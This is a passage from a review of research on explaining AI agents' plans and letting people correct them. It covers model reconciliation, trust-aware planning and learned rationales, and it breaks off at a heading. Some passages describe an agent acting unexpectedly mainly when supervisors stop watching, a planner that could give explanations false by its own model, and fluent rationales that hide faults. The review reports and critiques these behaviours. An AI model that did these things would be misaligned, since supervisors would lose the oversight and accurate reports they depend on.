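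People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no clear preference in the last two. This may partly depend on which alternative the contrastive version assumed people had in mind. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive version was "I did this because I have a spatula." This makes sense to someone who wondered why it didn't toss the pancake, but leaves out that the first side was ready. In one drone scenario, the drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station. The contrastive version explained why it wasn't charging yet but omitted its low battery, which was surely what most people wanted to know.

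People trusted the agents more after reading contrastive explanations than after reading full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.04). But people who saw no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less likely than those who read none to believe the agent had done the right thing.

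Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations can reduce trust, but an error in the wording may also have contributed. In two drone scenarios, the request was to deliver supplies, but the full explanation printed in the paper's appendix gives the drone's task as guiding a rescuer. The contrastive versions leave out that line. If participants saw the same text, some may have trusted the drone less because its explanation was wrong, rather than because it was long.

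The study gives some reason to prefer short answers to long ones when the answer addresses the alternative the person has in mind. It doesn't show that short answers help people calibrate their trust, because the agents' actions were all meant to be sensible and participants never had to spot a bad one. Participants also didn't do any task with the agents, so the study provides no evidence about performance.

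### What the planner guarantees and what a language model can spoil

A planner is sound if every plan it returns achieves the goals according to its description of the task. To establish a conflict, it must also be able to prove that no plan exists. For {B, C, D}, the program needs a proof that the robot can't do all three errands, and a plan for each pair. If the planner runs out of time without a proof, it hasn't established a conflict, and a well-designed interface would make this clear.

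A proper proof makes the answer only as reliable as the description of the task. If the battery actually holds 9 units, the robot can do both A and B, and the planner's proof is wrong about the real robot because it assumed a different capacity. In the 2022 study, some people who received no explanations wanted to ask about the task itself, such as whether a truck could leave a package somewhere for another truck to collect. A list of conflicts doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about what the task allows.

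The guarantee also covers only whether the answers are true of the possible plans, not whether they describe how the planner chose this one. A conflict shows that including a wish would mean giving up others, but that may not be why the planner left it out. Sometimes the answer to "Why not?" is that the plan can include the wish without giving up any others, and the planner left it out because nobody had insisted on it.

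A language model can mistranslate a person's goals before the planner starts. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals written by video-game testers into a standard planning language. Each model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. But if errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would get all 19 goals in a list right only 46% of the time.

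The planner may not catch these errors. Silveira and Martins (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, point out that a translated problem can be well formed and solvable and still have the wrong goal or starting situation. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) warns that a model may weaken a goal or omit a constraint. If the nurse writes "Take the sample to the laboratory before noon" and the model drops "before noon", the planner can return a valid plan that delivers the sample at 2 p.m. Dropping a constraint usually makes a problem easier to solve, so finding a plan is poor evidence that the translation was right.

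Fouilhé and colleagues avoided this risk in their experiment by switching off the part that translates new goals. They did test how the model interpreted questions, and it classified 91 of 100 correctly. Most of the failures were unnecessary requests for clarification, or cases where the model treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it without using the program that computes conflicts. Answers produced without that program are not guaranteed to be correct, although they may look the same to the user.

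Nobody measured whether the model worded the program's answers correctly, and small changes in wording could matter a great deal. If the model wrote "You can't keep B or D" instead of "You can't keep both B and D", the nurse would give up an errand unnecessarily. A true summary can also mislead if it is incomplete. If the nurse asks for all four errands and the model mentions only the conflict between A and B, she may drop B and find that the task is still impossible. One conflict is enough to show why her selection fails, but to fix it she needs a set of errands to drop that resolves every conflict.

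The risk increases when a language model can change the description of the task as well as the goals. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, built such a system for factory equipment. When no plan exists, a solver finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the language model explains the conflict and proposes a repair. The model made concrete proposals in three of four such cases. But the solver checks a new plan only against the changed description. If a repair describes a machine as able to do something it can't, the plan will still look valid.

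The system requires the user's approval before it changes anything, but this helps only if she notices the mistake. Fouilhé and colleagues' system shows its interpretation of each question before answering. Restating the goals in a similar way would let the nurse see that "before noon" was missing in time to put it back.

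## What if the person and the agent understand the task differently?

The conflicts a planner finds hold only for its model of the task, and the nurse may understand the task differently. If she thinks the main corridor is clear, the robot's detour looks like a mistake, even though it is the best route on the robot's map. Telling her that the detour is the best route won't help, because she believes the corridor is a better one.

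In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call an explanation a soliloquy when the planner justifies its plan in terms that the person doesn't share. They propose an alternative called model reconciliation, in which the planner gives the person only the missing facts she needs to see that the plan is the best one.

### The smallest set of facts

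A model here consists of the starting situation, the goals and the available actions, with the requirements, effects and cost of each action. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot plans with its model Mᴿ, while the person judges the plan by her own model Mᴴ. She needs an explanation when

C(π, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ) but C(π, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ)

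An explanation E is a set of changes to her model, each of which brings it into line with the robot's. It is complete if the plan is the cheapest one in the changed model:

C(π, Mᴴ + E) = C\*(Mᴴ + E)

A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with as few changes as possible.

Suppose the nurse thinks that the main corridor costs 5, the detour by the service lift costs 9 and a third route by the main lift costs 11. The robot knows three things that she doesn't. Porters are moving a bed along the corridor, which raises that route's cost to 15. The service lift has a new lock that opens only with a staff pass, and the robot carries one.

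| Facts the nurse learns | Cheapest route in her model | Does the detour look best? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor (5) | No |
| Bed | Service lift (9) | Yes |
| Lock | Corridor (5) | No |
| Pass | Corridor (5) | No |
| Bed and lock | Main lift (11) | No |
| Bed and pass | Service lift (9) | Yes |
| Lock and pass | Corridor (5) | No |
| All three | Service lift (9) | Yes |

The fact about the bed is enough to explain the detour, so it is the minimally complete explanation. The program finds it by starting from the nurse's model and changing one fact at a time to match the robot's, calling a planner at each step to check whether the detour is now the optimal plan. It tries single facts before pairs, so the first set that works is also the smallest. To save time, it starts with facts about the actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the nurse expects.

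With n differences, there can be 2ⁿ models to check, and each is a new planning problem. On four block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten. The explanations were often short, and one to three changes were enough on the block-stacking and Mars-rover problems when the models differed in ten ways. On logistics problems with five differences, though, the person needed four or all five.

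### Explanations that later facts can overturn

Suppose the nurse knows about the bed and then sees the new lock on the service lift. In her model the robot can no longer use that lift, so the detour looks wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. It is the smallest explanation that stays complete whichever of the remaining differences she discovers later:

C(π, Mᴴ + E + F) = C\*(Mᴴ + E + F), for every set F of remaining differences

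In the example, this explanation covers only the bed and the pass. The robot doesn't need to mention the lock, because a nurse who finds the lock will already know that the robot can open it.

To find such an explanation, the program works backwards from the robot's model, looking for the largest set of facts the robot can leave out without any combination of them making the plan look wrong. This took 5 to 18 minutes on block-stacking problems whose minimally complete explanations took about two minutes at most. The extra fact is probably worth including for a robot that the nurse sees every day, since she has many chances to discover what it left out.

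### Do people explain plans this way?

In a second paper titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 students to play a robot in a damaged building. The students had to justify 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on it. Twelve students had no limit and mostly marked every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible and mostly marked a minimally complete set of changes. Most students thought the map changes were necessary, but fewer thought them sufficient, and some added notes comparing the route with alternatives.

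In a second study, 27 people played the supervisor outside the building. They saw a route on their own outdated map and judged whether it was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

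This is weak evidence of calibration. The robot never proposed a route that would fail, so people had little reason to trust it less. After a complete explanation the right answer was always "best", so anyone who simply believed the robot would have got it right. Incomplete explanations were a better test, because on some maps they showed that the route would work but not that it was the best. People generally noticed the difference.

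### Explaining or doing what the person expects

A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects. Researchers call a plan explicable if it is the best plan in the person's model, or close to it. The delivery robot could follow the bed slowly down the corridor, which is the route the nurse expects, but the plan's cost would be 15 instead of 9.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner weigh these options against each other. It chooses the plan and explanation that minimise

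|E| + α · (C(π, Mᴿ) − C\*(Mᴿ))

provided that the plan is the best one in the person's updated model. Here |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, and α sets how heavily the extra cost of the plan counts. The detour with one fact scores 1, while the corridor with no facts scores 6α. The robot therefore takes the detour and explains if α is above 1/6, and takes the corridor if α is lower.

On the maps from the 27-person study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts of explanation. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact, and fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. Even the most explicable plan sometimes needs an explanation. In one example, rubble blocks the route the supervisor expects. The robot can clear a different passage and explain one change to the map, or take its best route and explain three.

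The formula counts only the robot's costs. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the effort the supervisor spends reading the facts and checking a strange plan.

### Spending trust after earning it

The best balance may also change as people come to trust the robot. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) modelled a supervisor who watches the robot less as her trust grows. If she sees an unexpected plan, she may stop the robot and trust it less. If she isn't watching and the robot succeeds, her trust grows whichever plan it followed. Over many tasks, the robot can therefore do best by behaving as expected at first and using its more efficient but unexpected plans later, when she is less likely to be watching.

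In a test of this, 79 people each supervised a simulated office robot for ten rounds. In each round they could watch the robot or label images for extra points, and they lost points if the robot failed. They rated their trust after every round. The trust-aware robot used the expected plan at the lower two of four trust levels and its own most efficient plan at the upper two.

In the last round, trust in the trust-aware robot (24 people) averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.55 for a robot that chose between the two plans at random (20 people) and 0.39 for one that always used its lowest-cost plan (17 people). Trust grew fastest with a robot that always did what people expected (18 people), though its lead over the trust-aware robot was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). But the total cost of plans and monitoring averaged 3,170 for that robot and 156 for the trust-aware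 one.

Most of this difference seems to come from one of the four tasks, in which the expected plan had a cost of 500 and the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 19. In the other three tasks, the expected plan's cost was at most 9 higher than the lowest. People whose trust had reached the highest level saw the 500-cost task every time, and six rounds of it would account for 3,000 of the 3,170.

Zahedi and colleagues excluded anyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, and their statistics imply that about 52 of the 79 people remained. The excluded people may have trusted the robot most, so removing them could have distorted the comparison. The robot's map was correct throughout, so full trust in the robot was justified. This policy would be risky with a less reliable robot, because the robot does surprising things mainly when people have stopped checking.

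### When a teammate misunderstands the goal

A person can know the map perfectly and still misunderstand what counts as success. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes built a robot that infers such misunderstandings from a teammate's moves, using a method they call Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE).

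The robot starts with the full list of rewards in the task and trains a policy for each combination that the person might know about. Suppose one corner of a grid is worth 10 points and another is worth 100. If she heads for the 10, the policy trained without the larger reward predicts her moves best, so she probably doesn't know about it. The robot scores each possible misunderstanding i by how well it predicts her moves T:

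exp(P(T | i)) / Σⱼ exp(P(T | j))

If the person's moves have a probability of 0.6 under one misunderstanding and 0.1 under the only other one, the formula gives the first a score of 62%. Bayes' rule with even starting odds would give it 86%, so the formula favors the likelier misunderstanding less strongly.

The robot then adds each missing reward in turn to the list it presumes she has, simulates how she would continue, and picks the reward that would improve her result most. If the correction is worth interrupting her, the robot tells her what will go wrong and why.

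In the experiment, 26 people filled a six-by-six grid with coloured blocks alongside a robot arm, under rules similar to Sudoku. When someone picked a block that would make the game unsolvable, the robot interrupted before they placed it. It told ten people only that the move would lead to failure, and told another ten which rule they would end up breaking. The other six made no such mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them.

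Eight of ten games ended in failure when the robot gave no reasons, compared with two of ten when it gave them. Tabrez and colleagues had not predicted this, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02 on Fisher's exact test). People also found the robot significantly more helpful when it gave reasons. Several people who received no reasons wrote that they had not trusted the warnings.

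This result fits the earlier team experiments, because people were about to make a mistake and could still choose another block. But the robot had learned every solution in advance, so people only had to believe it. One participant still thought their own move had been right, but found the robot easy to trust once it gave a reason.

The experiment doesn't show that RARE diagnosed people's misunderstandings correctly. The researchers had taught everyone the rules and checked their understanding, so most mistakes probably came from failing to think ahead. But RARE attributes every mistake to a missing reward. It also can't detect a reward that the person has imagined, and each additional reward doubles the number of combinations it has to consider.

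### When the robot doesn't know what the person thinks

The original model reconciliation method assumes that the robot already has the person's model, written in the same planning language as its own. In practice, nobody can give the robot a complete list of what a nurse believes.

One solution is to prepare for several models the person might have. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) describes a method by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati that finds an explanation that works for all of them. If some nurses know about the lock and others don't, the robot can tell them all about the bed and the pass, and both groups will see why it takes the detour, though some people will hear more than they need. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati instead estimated the person's model from the alternative she suggests. A nurse who asks "Why not the corridor?"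 presumably thinks it is clear.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) uses people's feedback to train a model that predicts how an explanation will affect them, instead of writing out their beliefs. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot learns about the person's model by offering an explanation and revising it after each reply.

Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, give each possible model of the person's beliefs a probability and update it as the conversation continues. If a person thinks an argument has probability p, the models consistent with it share a total probability of p and the others share 1 − p. In their example, eight models start at 12.5% each. The person rates their confidence in an argument at 0.6, which the method converts to a probability of 67% because people tend to underrate high probabilities. Two of the models fit the argument,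 so each rises to 33.5%. In a test on dialogues with 184 people about a venue for a company event, the method estimated people's beliefs better than earlier methods did.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that doesn't use a stored model of the person. If the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, for example, a language model checks whether the robot has such cups in its records, has detected one in the room, and has met the requirements for grasping it. The explanation given to the user is the first mismatch found.

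On 24 test questions, each run three times, the system explained undetected objects correctly every time and unmet requirements 79% of the time. Some errors came from strange names in the robot's records, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a glossary raised accuracy on unmet requirements to 92%. A model that saw the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse. No users took part, so the tests can't show whether the explanations improve trust or teamwork.

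### When the robot is wrong

Model reconciliation checks a plan against the robot's model, which may be wrong. Suppose the bed has left the corridor but is still on the robot's map. If the robot mentions the bed and the nurse believes it, the detour becomes the best plan in her model, so the explanation counts as complete. It is also faithful, because the robot did take the detour to avoid the bed. But the nurse has now replaced a correct belief with a false one and accepted a bad route.

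The explanation at least gives the user a fact to check. In Besch and colleagues' system, the user can object, for example by telling the robot that the microwave is open, and the system then corrects the robot's record. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure of its model should heavily penalize failing when no one is watching, so that people don't come to trust it more than they should.

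A robot could also deliberately mislead people. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only changes that agree with the robot's model, but they point out that without this rule a planner could give explanations that are false according to that model.

### When people change more than one belief

The method also assumes that the person adds exactly the stated facts to her model and then plans as well as the computer. In the 27-person study, people asked for explanations about a third of the time even when the route was already the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of finding the best route and partly to the penalties in the game. People may also prefer one explanation to another of the same size, since users value some changes more than others that are equivalent in theory, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and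 Decision Making* (2020).

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) tested how people deal with contradictions. One of the general rules in the study was that worried people find it hard to concentrate. Someone who then hears of a worried person concentrating well can give up either the rule or the belief that this person was worried.

When 62 people explained such contradictions themselves, 83% of the classifiable explanations changed or dropped a rule. In a second experiment, 60 people received an explanation first, and 86% of their revisions changed a rule or several beliefs. Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions non-minimal because a rule contains more information than a single fact, though they acknowledge that changing either one is acceptable under a classical theory of belief revision.

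Their third experiment tested the assumption more directly by replacing each general rule with specific cases and counting the beliefs that people changed. The 60 participants changed more beliefs than they needed to in 67% of revisions. The simplest problems required only one change, but people made 2.14 on average. The extra changes may be sensible, since someone who learns that good coping strategies help worried people concentrate has reason to doubt every case of the rule. The problems were about everyday events, so people may respond differently to a robot's plan.

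If they respond in the same way, a nurse who hears about the bed may conclude that the robot avoids the corridor whenever porters are busy. The robot would record that she had learned one fact, although she had adopted a general rule. If it returned along the busy corridor ten minutes later, she would be surprised, and nothing in its record would indicate that she needed an explanation.

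## Can people improve an agent by writing or correcting explanations?

Model reconciliation corrects the nurse's beliefs, but sometimes she knows something that the robot doesn't. Her own explanations can then be useful. She can describe the robot's habits to her colleagues, give the robot reasons to learn from, or correct the reasons it gives her.

The simplest approach is for people who know a system well to write down what they have noticed. Ferguson and colleagues studied the record of a program that answers questions about pictures and wrote four rules about it. For example, it was almost always right when the answer was a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong when it had to read letters or numbers. About 200 people saw these rules while predicting whether the program would answer correctly, and about 200 made predictions without them. The rules raised accuracy from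 61.4% to 63.9%, a small but statistically significant gain. Someone would have to rewrite such rules whenever the program learned something new.

### Reusing a trainer's instructions

An agent that keeps learning needs explanations that change as its behavior changes. *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2017) presents Instruction-based Behavior Explanation, a method that words these explanations using the instructions of the agent's trainer. The trainer gives instructions such as "fall to the left" while the agent learns to land a rocket on the moon. Nobody defines the instructions for the agent, so it has to infer what they mean.

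It does this by looking at how the situation changed over the n steps after each instruction:

Δs = sₜ₊ₙ − sₜ

The program keeps only the highest-scoring runs, on the assumption that an agent that scored well was probably doing what the trainer asked. It sorts the changes in those runs into clusters of similar movements and labels each cluster with the average instruction given at those moments. "Left" counts as −1, "straight down" as 0 and "right" as 1, so a cluster with three moments of "left" and one of "straight down" averages −0.75. After rescaling, the labels can express degrees of movement that the trainer had no words for.

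To explain itself, the agent simulates its policy n steps ahead, finds the cluster that matches the predicted change, and displays that cluster's label. The explanation is therefore based on what the policy would do, and it changes when the policy does. People can learn from it what the agent will do next, but not why.

Nine students watched the start of 20 landings and predicted where the rocket would come down. Five of them also saw the agent's explanations. The two groups' accuracy differed significantly in only two landings, and chance alone would produce about one such difference in 20 comparisons. The explanation helped people in one of the two landings and misled them in the other. In that landing, the rocket drifted gently to the left, but the display stayed near the centre because the clusters distinguished movements to the right more finely than movements to the left.

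The test was also easier than real use would be. The instructions came from a fixed rule that compared the rocket's position with the landing flags, and a human trainer would be less consistent. The agent predicted its future with the same physics engine that ran the game, so its forecasts had no errors.

### Reasons that sound human

People usually explain their actions by giving reasons. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a person had performed it. For a later version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) asked 60 people to play Frogger and explain each move aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after every move while software transcribed the explanation, which players could correct. This produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons.

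Ehsan and colleagues then trained a neural network to turn a game situation and a move into a sentence, much as a translation program turns French into English. One version received only the squares near the frog and tended to give short reasons about the next step. The other received the whole board and gave longer reasons that mentioned later moves.

In the first of two studies, 128 people rated the network's reasons for five moves well above reasons picked at random from the players' recordings, but below the best human ones. In the second, people compared the network's two versions and said, by 48 to 15, that the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent's ability. Many thought it showed that the agent was planning ahead.

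Both versions explained the same moves, so the difference in confidence came entirely from the wording. The moves came from human players, and there was no record of an agent's performance to show whether the confidence was deserved.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons may not reveal how an agent really decides. The network receives the situation and the move, but not the action values or other calculations behind the move. If two agents make the same move in the same situation for different reasons, it gives them the same explanation. Ehsan and colleagues also found that an agent could play Frogger well with only the squares around the frog as input. The whole-board version, which people preferred, could explain that agent's move by citing a distant log that was not in its input.

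A delivery robot trained on porters' spoken reasons would have the same problem. If it misread a shadow as an obstacle and left the corridor, it might say that it left "to give the patient some privacy" because porters often say that. A nurse who heard this would probably trust the robot more and would have no reason to report the fault.

### Training an agent on a person's reasons

When a person explains why an action is good or bad, the explanation only has to help the agent learn, not describe the agent's reasoning. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a method for learning from such explanations. A trainer who marks an action as bad also draws boxes around the parts of the image that matter to the decision.

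Every few games, the trainer watches a recording of the agent. Software detects and tracks objects, so she can often just deselect the irrelevant ones instead of drawing boxes. The program then makes several copies of each image, blurring everything outside the boxes by different amounts:

copy = M · x + (1 − M) · blur(x)

Here x is the image, and M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere. The blurring is safe if the trainer has marked everything relevant, because the blurred copy should then call for the same action as the original.

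The agent learns from the trainer's judgement through a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. If she marked action a as good, the loss is

max Q − Q(s, a)

which is zero when the agent already rates a highest. If she marked it as bad and the agent rates it highest, the loss is

Q(s, a) − (second-highest Q − margin)

If the agent already prefers another action, a bad mark adds nothing. The program calculates this loss, L_A, for both the original image and the copies. A separate loss, L_I, is the average difference between the action values in the original and those in the copies. The total is

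L = L_A + 0.1 · L_I

Suppose the delivery robot is about to drive into a bed. The nurse marks "forward" as bad and draws a box around the bed. These are the robot's action values:

| | Forward | Wait | Turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Copy with everything except the bed blurred | 4 | 5 | 3 |

With a margin of 1, the loss for the original image is 6 − (5 − 1) = 2. For the copy it is 0, because the robot already prefers to wait. Blurring the background lowered the value of going forward by 2, so something outside the box had been raising it, perhaps a poster the robot associates with clear corridors. L_I is (2 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67, and reducing it teaches the robot to ignore the poster. A bad mark alone would not have shown the robot which part of the image caused its error.

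Guan and colleagues ran most of their tests with a simulated trainer. Models already trained on each game rated the agent's actions, and hand-written rules drew boxes around the relevant objects. On Pong and a small taxi game, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with 35% less experience and feedback. On the driving game Enduro, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while an earlier method that used only good and bad ratings took 120,000. In the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same program without the boxes.

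EXPAND was also tested with human trainers, but only on Enduro and with three runs of each method. In up to 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,026 judgements with marked regions, or 2,405 when they only rated actions as good or bad. The agent learned significantly more from the explained judgements, even though there were fewer of them. This is encouraging, since marking the regions took little extra time, but three runs on one game are too few to tell how well the method would work with other trainers or tasks.

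The benefit also depends on how the program uses the marks. Ferguson and colleagues improved a program that answers questions about pictures by training it to rely on the regions people considered important. With marks for only 6% of its training images, it answered 46.7% of a difficult set of questions correctly, compared with 41.2% for earlier methods built on the same program. Guan and colleagues later tried a similar approach, training their agent's attention to match the trainer's boxes, but the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of their five games.

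### Correcting the agent's own sentence

With EXPAND, the person explains and the agent learns, but the agent tells her nothing about why it made the mistake. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, used the same sentence for both purposes. Their program plays a copy of *Super Mario Bros.* and explains its moves by filling in a template, which has roughly this form:

Because [feature] is [value] and [feature] is [value], it is [certain / probable / …] that [action] is [safe / dangerous]. Therefore I plan to take [action] to achieve [goal].

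The program chooses two features that often occur in situations of similar value where it takes the same action. It bases the level of danger on what it has learned about the results of its actions, and describes a probability above 90% as "certain". To find the goal, it simulates the next two seconds and names the kind of reward that grew most. A user can also ask "Why didn't you jump right?" The program then compares the two actions and looks for a change in the situation that would have made it jump.

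One fault made Mario run into enemies when there were coins above him. The explanation described running right as certainly safe, even though it was about to kill him. The explanation was wrong about the game, but it was useful because it accurately reported the program's estimate of the danger. A fluent explanation learned from human players might have hidden the mistake.

The user repairs the fault by picking new values from menus in the sentence, such as "jump right" for the action and "kill an enemy" for the goal. The program then practises in situations that match the chosen features. It starts each attempt with the suggested action, then mostly follows its old policy, with some random moves. The share of random moves starts at 20% and rises by five percentage points after each failure. The program earns a reward only for reaching the chosen goal. After three successes, it copies what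 it has learned into every situation with the same features. The process takes 5 to 30 seconds.

Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning tried to repair three faults that stopped Mario from finishing a level. Twelve succeeded, and the repairs took 25 minutes on average. Eight of the thirteen made every change they wanted. For comparison, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight new programs with redesigned rewards, which took three to seven hours each. Two of the programs still had all three faults, and the other six had only the one that made Mario run into enemies.

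Non-experts can quickly repair a learned policy. It is less clear how much the explanations helped, because no group had the repair menus without the explanations. Users most often named the action and goal menus as the most useful part. They might have done nearly as well by pausing the game and choosing a better move.

A repair can also affect situations it was not meant for. If the nurse tells the robot to take the service lift because there is a bed in the corridor and it is morning, the robot may do so every morning, even when the bed is against the wall and leaves plenty of room. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that contradictory repairs to similar situations can cause new unwanted behaviour. They asked users whether the repaired program finished the test level, but did not measure how it played on other levels.

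### When corrections cancel out

Ferguson and colleagues wanted to let people adapt a program to a new purpose by editing its explanations. In one test, a detector had to recognise a new type of aircraft from a single picture. The detector offered five features, and people chose one that should count against a match.

Participants picked a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, so they clearly understood something about the explanation. But their wrong choices damaged the detector almost as much as their right ones improved it. Accepting all their edits changed its F1 score by only 0.006 on average, which hardly justified the effort.

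In a second version, people painted distinctive parts of the aircraft, such as a wing tip, and marked parts of other pictures as similar or different. Some improved the detector in a way the designers hadn't intended, by refining a part using only pictures that did not match it. People who knew the system seemed to do better than newcomers. Ferguson and colleagues describe this work as unfinished, so their case for editable explanations depends more on expected gains than on measured ones. A system that accepts edits also needs a way to reject harmful ones.

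### Can people tell whether a correction helped?

One safeguard is to let the person compare the old and new policies before adopting a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* reports an experiment in which 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small board. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and replaced actions they disliked. The program then offered a new policy that matched their corrections more closely.

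Many of these updates made the agent worse. In a control group, which received every update automatically without seeing a demonstration, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board where people had corrected it, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards. A correction can therefore improve the agent on the board where it was made and make it worse on others.

The other participants saw the two policies side by side and chose one. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the policies' scores differed most.

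| | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised updates that made the agent worse across boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Recognised updates that improved the agent on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 4.98 | 4.90 |
| "Helped me see how my feedback changed" the behaviour | 5.06 | 4.55 |
| Agent's ability compared with their own (1–7) | 3.13 | 3.64 |

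People who saw the same board again accepted most of the harmful updates, although the instructions had warned that updates could make the agent worse. They were just as satisfied with their demonstrations as the group that spotted most of the harmful updates, and thought they could see the effects of their feedback more clearly. Replaying the corrected case is poor evidence that a robot has improved overall, even though it is the obvious way to show a nurse that the robot has learned what she taught it.

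Seeing the board with the largest difference also helped people decide when to rely on the agent. At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. Only in the group that saw this board were the agents of people who let the agent play significantly better than those of people who played themselves (p = 0.006). This group's final agents averaged 9.77, against 9.02 for people who saw random boards. The control group's agents scored 8.11, but its members couldn't refuse an update, so that comparison overstates the value of the demonstration.

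I doubt that this result would carry over directly to a real robot. The program used the true scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference, and a program that has that rule can work out which policy is better without asking anyone. People's judgement matters most when nobody has written down exactly what they want. The program would then have to choose demonstrations another way, perhaps by looking for situations where the policies act differently, as some policy summaries do. The updates also came from a set of six already trained policies, which may differ more visibly than a policy before and after a small correction.

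### What correcting a system does to trust

People in the gridworld study tended to assume that their feedback had helped, so correcting an agent might seem to make people trust it too much. Research on human teams also suggests that people trust a leader more when the leader considers their input and less when the leader ignores it.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), by contrast, found that asking people for feedback reduced their trust, in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone judged whether each picture was right. In half the conditions, people also had to correct the boxes and were told that the program would learn from their corrections after every 30 pictures. The researchers had actually prepared all the results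 beforehand. The program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%, but everyone saw 18 errors in total.

People who corrected the boxes thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less (both p < 0.01). The study found no sign that these effects depended on whether the program improved, though people generally noticed when it did. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them more memorable, because people have to spend time redrawing wrong boxes but pass quickly over correct ones.

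The people who corrected boxes were also the only ones who believed that the program was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two factors by adding two new groups to some of the earlier data, with accuracy fixed at 80%. Among these 107 people, believing that the program was learning made no significant difference. Those who corrected boxes thought it had changed more for the worse, but the effect on perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050) and there was no significant effect on trust. The paper's abstract still states that feedback lowered both perceived accuracy and trust, which fairly describes only the 2020 experiment.

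Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some people only judged or corrected the program's answer, while others also chose better words. Neither kind of feedback significantly affected perceived accuracy or trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels more like shaping the program than fixing its mistakes. That is possible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the text program gave reasons for its answers.

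All these programs classified single items, and none of them learned from the feedback, so correcting a real agent could have a different effect. But people's sense of progress was unreliable in every experiment where accuracy stayed at 80%. On average, they thought the face detector was getting worse and the text program was getting better. A nurse who has spent a week correcting the delivery robot should therefore compare its performance on the same routes before and after her corrections, including routes she never corrected.

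## Does taking part in an LLM agent's planning and execution help?

An LLM agent can write its plan in ordinary sentences, so a user can correct it before the agent acts. In a plan-then-execute approach, the agent writes out all its steps first, then carries them out one at a time. The plan explains what the agent will do, and editing it changes the agent's behaviour. Unlike a formal planner, an LLM can't guarantee that its plan will achieve the goals it was given, so someone has to check the plan for errors.

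### A plan that the user can edit

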